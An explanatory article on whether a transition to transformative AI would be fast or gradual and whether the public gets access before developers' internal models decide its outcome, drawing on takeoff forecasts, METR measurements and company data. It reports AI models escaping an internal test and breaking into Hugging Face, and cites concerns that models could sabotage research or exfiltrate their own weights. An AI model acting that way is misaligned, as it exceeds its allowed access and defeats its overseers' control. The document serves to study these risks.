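# Fast or gradual transition to transformative AI, and whether public access comes before or after it

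## What the question is, and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers who expect it disagree about whether the change would take months or decades. They also disagree about whether the public would be able to use the systems driving the change while it is happening, or only after a few organisations had determined its outcome.

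AI was in very wide use by late 2026, with OpenAI alone reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The organisations that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are usually called developers. They use a new model internally for weeks or months before any release, so the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly. Nobody knows whether the gap between internal and public models would widen, close or stop mattering during a transition to transformative AI.

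### The systems and the transition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and a less demanding one from Google DeepMind, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Both definitions describe what a system can do, while "transformative" describes its effect on the world, so a company could have AGI for a year and transform very little if only a few hundred people used it. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in practically every intellectual field.

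Takeoff is the period between when AI starts to clearly matter to the economy or to research and when it far exceeds human ability. It differs from a timeline, which is a forecast of when advanced AI arrives. Two people can both expect advanced AI in 2030 but disagree about how quickly it will improve after that. A fast transition is a takeoff of days to about a year, and a gradual one lasts several years or more. Even a gradual takeoff could be fast by historical standards. According to CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, the researcher Paul Christiano likens a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution run ten to a hundred times faster. The chapter also distinguishes speed from continuity, which is how closely progress follows a predictable path. Capabilities could rise quickly along a curve that everybody had predicted, or slowly over years with an unexpected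 jump.

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work by which people now make better AI systems. Definitions differ widely on how much of that work the systems must do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a loose definition, systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". A stricter one, which they also cite, requires a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. A good coding assistant arguably meets the first definition. Seventeen of the interviewees described a similar progression from the first to the second, which the study divides into three stages: AI speeds up human researchers, then takes over parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research alone.

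Some expect automated AI research to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI faster, until the process no longer needs people. Automation does not guarantee an explosion, because if each improvement were much harder to find than the last, automated research could proceed at a steady pace or even slow down.

### From the developer's servers to everyone's

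A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Access therefore depends on who holds the weights and whom the holder allows to use the model. Four levels of access matter for this question.

Internal deployment is the narrowest form of access. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, notes that a company might restrict its best model even further, to one closed-off group of its own staff. Under vetted access, the developer also admits selected outside organisations or people. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays, but the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use, change it, or quickly switch it off. With open weights, anyone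 can download the model's parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A model need not go through all these steps, and a developer can release a weaker model in its place. The usual method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. One of the PhD students whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected a company to train a large model, keep it internal, and distil it into the cheaper models that customers use. The company could then truthfully say it had released its new model, even though the public had no access to its full capability.

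The release lag is the time from a developer's first internal use of a capability to its general release. The follower lag is the time from one developer's reaching a capability to another's matching it. How much either lag matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. With a release lag of six months, the public would have systems close to the best for nearly all of a ten-year takeoff. In a five-month takeoff, the same lag would mean that the public first got access to the decisive systems after the takeoff had ended. Deciding between "before" and "after" in this sense means comparing the lag with the length of the takeoff, which requires a forecast of both.

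### Four questions in one

Debates about takeoff tend to conflate four questions. How fast is the transition? Do people outside the developer know what its best systems can do? Who may use those systems? And who controls them, meaning who decides what they work on, changes them, and shuts others out?

People can have knowledge of a model, access to it or control over it without having all three. A company may publish a long account of a model that it lets no outsiders use, which gives them knowledge without access. Hundreds of millions of people may use a chatbot without knowing that its maker has a better system. A paying subscriber has access but no control. The term "outsiders" is also imprecise, since a government can know what the public does not. When the interviewees in the study by Field and colleagues spoke of keeping a model internal, they generally meant withholding it from the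 public and customers, not necessarily from government agencies.

Most writing on the subject nevertheless combines the four into two scenarios, a slow takeoff and a fast one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the clearest statement of this view. It describes a slow takeoff as one in which everyone can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes dangerous, and the result comes out of the usual messy competition among governments and companies. A fast takeoff gives little warning, and whoever has the first such AI has complete control of the process. CeSIA makes the same link more cautiously, writing that a fast takeoff "might be more likely" to leave one system or organisation far ahead, while a slow one gives the others time to catch up. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 essay by the AI forecaster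 Daniel Kokotajlo, disputes half of this pairing by arguing that one group could still gain a decisive advantage in a slow takeoff.

Two invented cases show that the package can come undone.

Suppose that a company improves its AI a little every month for nine years. In the third year, it decides that it can earn more by using its best systems for its own research and businesses than by selling access to them. From then on, it sells only a version that is two years out of date. The product keeps improving, so customers and regulators notice nothing unusual. After nine years, the company has superintelligence, while the public still has a much weaker assistant. The transition was gradual, but also hidden and closed, with one company in control.

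Suppose a university group finds a simple training technique that works on models whose weights are already public, and posts a paper describing it the same evening. Within a week thousands of people have tried it on rented hardware, and within four months AI has gone from helping researchers to far surpassing them. This transition is about as fast as any that people forecast, yet the public learns of the technique on the same day as the experts, and no single organisation controls it. Nobody has time to prepare, even though the usual picture associates openness with years of warning.

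| | How long | Do outsiders know? | Who may use the best systems? | Who controls them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual picture, fast | Days to a year | Hardly, until late | The developer | One developer |
| Usual picture, gradual | Several years or more | Yes, well in advance | Most people | Many actors |
| The patient company | Nine years | Only of the older version | The company | The company |
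| The four-page paper | Four months | Yes, but with no warning | Anyone with hardware | Nobody in particular |

Both stories are possible, but that doesn't show how often speed, secrecy and concentration would go together. That depends on how developers behave, how quickly rivals copy them and what governments do.

### Where the question came from

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its best-known passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. It would be the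 last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Later quotations sometimes omit this condition, though Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* keeps it. The passage does not address who would own the machine or whether other people would know about it.

Those matters came up in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). People remember it as a debate about speed, and it was, but Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, whose tools are good at improving one another. The company might sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements to itself until it can burst out and "take over the world". Hanson asked what it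 would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. UberTool is fast, secret, closed and dominant, and its secrecy is part of the business plan rather than a by-product of speed.

A few days later Hanson estimated the probability that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Each estimate combines speed, warning and the number of winners, so readers can't tell how likely either man thought a sudden change with many winners was, or a slow one with a single winner. Yudkowsky came close to separating these questions when he objected to the title of another Hanson post, about what lets one competitor outrun the rest, and suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" instead.

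Much of the subject's present vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). For Bostrom, takeoff is the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to a summary in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6*, he calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries and moderate if it takes months or years. Much of what people now call a slow takeoff would have been moderate for Bostrom, which often causes confusion. In the next chapter, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. In an online discussion of that chapter (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), Christiano agreed that very fast change would probably produce such a lead, especially if it took the world by surprise, and saw little reason to expect one otherwise. Christiano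 later became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, so people who disagreed about the speed of takeoff could still agree about the effects of that speed.

### Why the order matters

The most obvious thing at stake is how well society can prepare. Schools, courts, armies and legislatures react to what they can see, and they learn much of what they know about AI from people using it. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 25 transcripts contain the worry that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models makes this worse, because society adjusts to older systems while newer ones are already in use. The essay adds that giving access to only a few outside researchers and officials would lose most of the benefit of public access, because awareness spreads when many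 people use the models.

Safety testing also depends on whether public access comes before or after transformative AI. Much of it now happens after release, when users find a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes the flaw in the next version. This works only if the public has the model and the fix arrives before the flaw does serious harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers' pre-release tests are not an adequate substitute, because by then a model could already have sabotaged research or copied its own weights out of the company during training or internal use. METR also objects that secret development puts the public at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". Public access has its own dangers, because it gives the model to people who want help with a cyberattack or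 a biological weapon.

The timing of public access also affects who holds power. If the strongest systems are widely available during the takeoff, rivals, critics and governments can use them to check the leading developer and one another. If the developer keeps them internal, it can use them to build their successors, and Stix and colleagues warn that the leading company would then be best placed to extend its lead. They fear a build-up of power that nobody outside the company detects and that could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. By the time the public could use the systems, it might no longer be able to restrain the company selling them.

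## How fast the transition would be

Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last run from minutes to decades, partly because the forecasters are timing different things.

### How to measure a takeoff

Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, and his moderate takeoff takes months or years. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes his fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days. He measures from the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, which makes the categories hard to apply because nobody could name the day AI reached that level. The same model may program better than professionals and still make plans that an intern would recognize as bad.

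Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) uses the growth of the world economy instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The version given by the research group AI Impacts adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts, because any four years that end in a one-year doubling also contain a doubling, and every takeoff would otherwise count as slow.

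World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year takes 100%. Christiano argues that AI good enough to produce, say, 50% growth will come before AI good enough to produce 100% growth, probably by years rather than months or decades.

Tom Davidson, who wrote a long report on takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy, timed what AI is able to do. His takeoff begins with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could automate all of them. "Could" is important here, since the measure includes abilities that nobody has put to use. Davidson gave these probabilities on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2100, and warned that they were still in flux:

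| What the clock covers | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks across the economy | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research only | not given | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Tasks across the economy, if AGI takes much less computing power to train | not given | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The takeoff in AI research looks slower because the measurement starts earlier. Davidson expects AI to take over AI research before most other work. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own development. The bottom row matters most to anyone who expects AGI within a few years, because AGI arriving that soon implies that it is relatively cheap to train.

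The probabilities are based on a simple calculation. "Effective compute" combines the computing power used to train a model with the quality of the training algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of those tasks. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take a little under six years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

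The size of the gap is the weakest part of the calculation. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees', which suggests that a modest increase in scale can bring a wide range of new abilities. But machines' strengths are uneven: they remember more than people do, never tire, and learn fastest where answers are easy to check. They might therefore take over the first fifth of cognitive work long before they could do the rest.

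### Smoothness, dates and economic effects

Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that takeoff would take less than a year even if progress followed a smooth curve throughout, because a smooth curve can be steep. So even if AI has always improved gradually, people may not have years to react.

The date of arrival is another source of confusion. Christiano often points out that a slow takeoff means more change sooner, because weaker AI would already be transforming the world before superintelligence appeared. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, objecting that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have its large effects later. Both statements can be true, because Christiano was counting back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021.

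The economic effects of AI may lag behind its technical progress. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He thought businesses would need about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, if the AI did what its makers intended. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers resist replacement, and most people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. Superhuman AI might overcome some of these obstacles quickly, for instance by persuading regulators that it was safe. Even so, if Davidson's guesses are right, the most important technical changes could be over while most offices still run much as before.

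### The trouble with measuring by output

Christiano's test uses a published statistic, and it keeps people from redefining "slow" after the fact. It can also give odd results. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while its share of the economy is too small to notice, then suddenly dominate growth.

A reply to that essay gives an example in which AI can replace people in any job and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI output grows from one unit to three while people produce about one, which raises total output from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced almost nothing, so total output was about one unit. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy doubles over those four years, so this takeoff just qualifies as slow.

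If AI output instead quadrupled every year, the economy's first one-year doubling would start when AI produced half as much as people. The economy would have grown by only about half in the four years before that, so the test would classify the takeoff as fast. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, and the classification depends on whether AI output triples or quadruples each year.

Kokotajlo's deeper objection, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, is that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come years before growth picks up, because the two may require different AI capabilities and take different amounts of time. AI can speed up the world economy only if it is cheaper than millions of workers and somebody builds the factories and robots. But a single system might become the power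 behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

Kokotajlo's historical comparison is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not rise sharply until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is loose, but it does show that control over much of the world can change hands without obviously changing growth statistics.

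Kokotajlo describes a cold war between superpowers in which most of the world's best AI research might not be for sale, and growth would stay low because governments were hoarding the technology. Christiano's output test would not show that a takeoff had begun. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense practically requires powerful AI to be in wide commercial use for long enough to double the economy. His test therefore measures access as well as speed, which makes the claim that slow takeoffs are open close to true by definition. The choice of measure also changes people's forecasts. In one discussion, Kokotajlo put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% by the output test.

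Kokotajlo's proposed replacement has a similar problem. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, there are small failures to learn from, many different kinds of AI, widespread alarm, many competing projects, and a world that has already become strange. These are good things to ask about, but a definition that includes public alarm and many competitors can't be used to test whether slower takeoffs produce them. Davidson's measure is the most useful of the three for that purpose, because it counts an ability whether a billion people use it or only one company does.

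### The case for a jump

Bostrom's reason for taking a fast takeoff seriously starts from an equation, which *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence rises explosively if effort grows a lot while improvement stays fairly easy. Bostrom suggested that improvement might be easy at first because of "overhangs", existing computer hardware and written knowledge that a new kind of software could use immediately. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected that AI developers had probably used up both already, and that each could give only one boost anyway. If so, the argument for an explosive rise depends mostly on how much effort grows.

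Bostrom also considered how a single missing insight could lead AI to leap from below human level to far above it. If programmers took a long time to find the insight, everything else might be ready when they did. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "grossly implausible" that a single insight would be enough, because human intelligence has many parts and AI research had progressed steadily over sixty years. The history of language models mostly supports this objection, since their abilities have grown through many increases in scale and many small improvements in training, with a few larger ideas years apart.

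Yudkowsky's best-known argument comes from evolution. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, chimpanzee and human brains are biologically very similar and little evolutionary time separates them, yet only humans have built cities. In this argument, the difference suggests that intelligence has some "secret sauce", and that an AI which acquired it could advance very quickly.

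Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, so a small change in what it favoured could greatly improve an ability it had neglected. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful at every step, so they will already have made the easy improvements. One reader raised the case of John von Neumann, who was much better at inventing technology than people of average intelligence, although his brain was about the same size. Christiano granted that his reply is weaker there, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for such aptitude. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but writing it moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That seems about right for an argument that rests on a single evolutionary event.

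Christiano argues for a gradual transition on the grounds that a slightly worse version of a thing is nearly always easier to make. So if many people are trying to build a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one first, and it will be almost as useful. The main exception he allows is nuclear weapons, where physics leaves a large gap between chemical and nuclear energy and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. AI Impacts also counts nuclear weapons among the abrupt jumps it found in historical technology trends. The question is then whether intelligence has a threshold like the one in a chain reaction.

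One reader suggested to Christiano that AI might be solving some crucial problem with a fundamentally inefficient type of algorithm, so that finding the right type would make it vastly faster overnight. Christiano knew of no such discovery that had had a large economic effect. He wrote that even one example would change his view a little, and that it would probably change a lot if such cases were common.

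Hanson came to a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thought intelligence had many parts that improve piecemeal across the whole economy, with innovations spreading from one firm to another, and he doubted that AGI would be a distinct product invented at a particular time and place. But he did not expect the change to be slow by ordinary standards. In an economic model he published in 2001, output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence is widely used, and far faster afterwards. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about how local the change would be.

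Much of the dispute is about what happens just before AGI. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says he expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then, whereas his opponents think something makes weak AI radically less useful. Developments since then have favoured Christiano on this point. AI that could do useful parts of AI research came well before AI that could do all of it, and companies started using it immediately. It is still unclear how soon AI will be able to do the remaining parts.

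### When AI does the research

Automated research could cause a fast takeoff by setting off an intelligence explosion, without anyone finding a missing insight. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that whether such an explosion would happen depends largely on one number, r.

Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips. Let S be the quality of its AI software, meaning how much useful work the software gets out of those chips, and let E be the total research effort put into improving the software so far. Each doubling of E yields r doublings of S, so S is proportional to E raised to the power r. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, the developer has to quadruple the total effort to make the software twice as good.

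Now let AI do all the research. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month on the same chips. But to double the software again, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives the time for each doubling compared with the last:

2^(1/r) / 2

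At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. At r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and at r = 0.8, it takes about 119% as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | About 12 years |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years |
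| 1.2 | 89% | About 3 years |
| 2 | 71% | About 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software roughly a thousand times as good. With r above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula allows infinitely many doublings in a finite period, which at r = 2 is less than 21 months. Real software would reach limits well before that, and r would fall as the easy improvements ran out. The important quantity is therefore how much AI improves before r drops below 1.

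The model is Bostrom's equation with its two quantities linked. Better software increases the effort going into further improvement, and r describes how quickly improvement gets harder. At r = 0.8, AI that does all the work still improves a great deal, but each step takes longer than the one before. Eth and Davidson thought r could well be above 1. It is hard to measure because researchers must estimate both how much effort went into past progress and how much of that progress came from better software rather than more chips.

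The main objection to predictions of a fast transition, which Whitfill and Wu examined in 2025, is that AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people or machines to think of them. A company that suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. The researchers could choose experiments more carefully, but most of them would be waiting for chips.

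If the simple model is changed so that research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, doubling labour alone raises effort by a factor of only about 1.4. Progress would then speed up only if r were above 2. At r = 1.2, which gives an explosion in the simple model, each doubling would take about 26% longer than the last. If labour and chips had to be combined in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, extra AI researchers would soon add nothing.

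The usual reply is that better researchers can partly make up for scarce chips. They can run smaller experiments, drop bad ideas sooner and make the training code faster, so the same hardware can run more experiments. Until 2026, there was little direct evidence of how much this helps.

### What the time horizons show

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long human experts take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

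Growth in the time horizon has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at a seven-month doubling time. If that continued, models would handle tasks of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

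METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR's tests contain few long tasks that people have done under timed conditions. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

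It is also unclear how much more capable an AI system becomes when its time horizon doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this easy stretch. The finding also makes recent growth more impressive, because models have kept up the pace in a range where longer tasks are harder.

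A bigger worry is that the tests may not resemble research. They favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR has tried to test judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

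*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Real work is messier than a test, and a model has to cope with incompletely stated goals and other people's code. A date for full automation found by extrapolating METR's trend is probably too early, but if both horizons grew at the same rate, the gap would delay automation by only a year or two. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 takes about 18 months to make up.

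### Evidence from inside the developers

Company data can provide evidence that benchmarks cannot, though outsiders have little means of checking it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. It also reported that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code does not necessarily mean better work. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company suspects that this estimate was also somewhat too high.

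Anthropic regularly tests its models on an AI research task in which they speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Faster code can also help offset the shortage of chips, because it lets a developer run more experiments on the ones it has.

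In another test, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the starting point and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

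Anthropic still sees a large human advantage in choosing problems. It looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 suggested something better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The comparison is with researchers' worse decisions, so the improvement over five months is more informative than either score.

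Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only set directions, which is a few per cent of the work, each of them can direct far more research than before. Progress would speed up considerably but not explode, because every cycle would still need human attention, which would eventually limit the pace.

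In September, the company's chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same month Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Amodei sees more of the evidence than almost anyone, and he was using it to argue for slowing down, so his claim is unlikely to be just advertising. However, his essay does not measure how much faster progress had become.

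In November, METR reported on eleven weeks its staff had spent at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

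METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This number matters most for the feedback argument and is the hardest to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. METR also measured the acceleration from October 2025, whereas Amodei dated the change to summer 2026. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the early part of the acceleration.

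### Whether the loop would keep accelerating

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the METR result gives strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

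He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in useful labour. The last step also looks a little stronger, since some recent progress came from new training methods that made AI easier to improve.

Computing power matters at the middle step. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in its computing power, and Davidson says this rules out the strictest form of the objection, on which extra labour would have made hardly any difference. A shortage of chips could still slow progress later, because a developer that has doubled its research speed may have used up the easiest ways of saving computing power, and some new algorithms may work only at scales that need more chips. Davidson concludes that it "could go either way", but that even without an explosion, full automation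 would make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil discusses a "software-only singularity", in which AI running on a fixed stock of chips improves itself so much that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years; Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040.

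That date is not evidence of how fast a takeoff would go once it began. On speed, Erdil claims only that the evidence so far does not justify much confidence in a loop that keeps gaining strength over many orders of magnitude. This is reasonable, because METR found one doubling of speed at one company, and an explosion would need many more, most of them after the easy savings in computing power had been used up.

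The public would fall much further behind under the faster forecast. If AI keeps improving at its present rate, a developer that holds a model back for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, puts its customers six weeks of progress behind. If AI made ten years of progress in six months, the same delay would put them behind by more than two years of progress at the present rate.

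## Whether outsiders would know

A developer whose internal systems were two years ahead of those its customers could use would be less worrying if the customers knew about the gap. They could ask what the better system was doing, and governments could plan for its arrival. But outsiders can know a lot about a system and still not know the most important fact about it.

### Existence, ability and use

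Outsiders may know that a system exists, what it can do, or how its developer is using it to build its successor. Any one of these can be public while the others stay secret.

In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reported that OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but would not release it for months. The public therefore knew that the model existed and one thing it could do, but could not tell from the competition result whether it was also helping to train the next model.

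Developers sometimes disclose that they use AI to develop AI, but little else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Readers can't tell from this how much of the work Codex does or how often a person checks it.

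Outsiders can learn that an ability exists before they know which system has it. In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an internal test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own.

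Use affects the speed of a transition most, because a model that does good research changes how fast every later model arrives. It is also the hardest of the three to see from outside, since customers never interact with a model that is used to rewrite training code.

### Why a breakthrough could stay hidden

The argument that a breakthrough would stay secret has three premises: the evidence would be inside the company, in test scores, research logs and the model itself; anything visible from outside, such as a new data centre, would have other explanations; and the people who knew would keep quiet. If all three are true, the public would learn of the breakthrough only when the company chose to announce it.

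Most of the evidence is inside the companies. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, says that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments", and AI Frontiers describes policymakers as "flying blind". But companies like to publicize their successes. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros of a certain function behave as the hypothesis predicts, and the model raised this to 67.2%. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) noted that this also came from an unreleased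 model.

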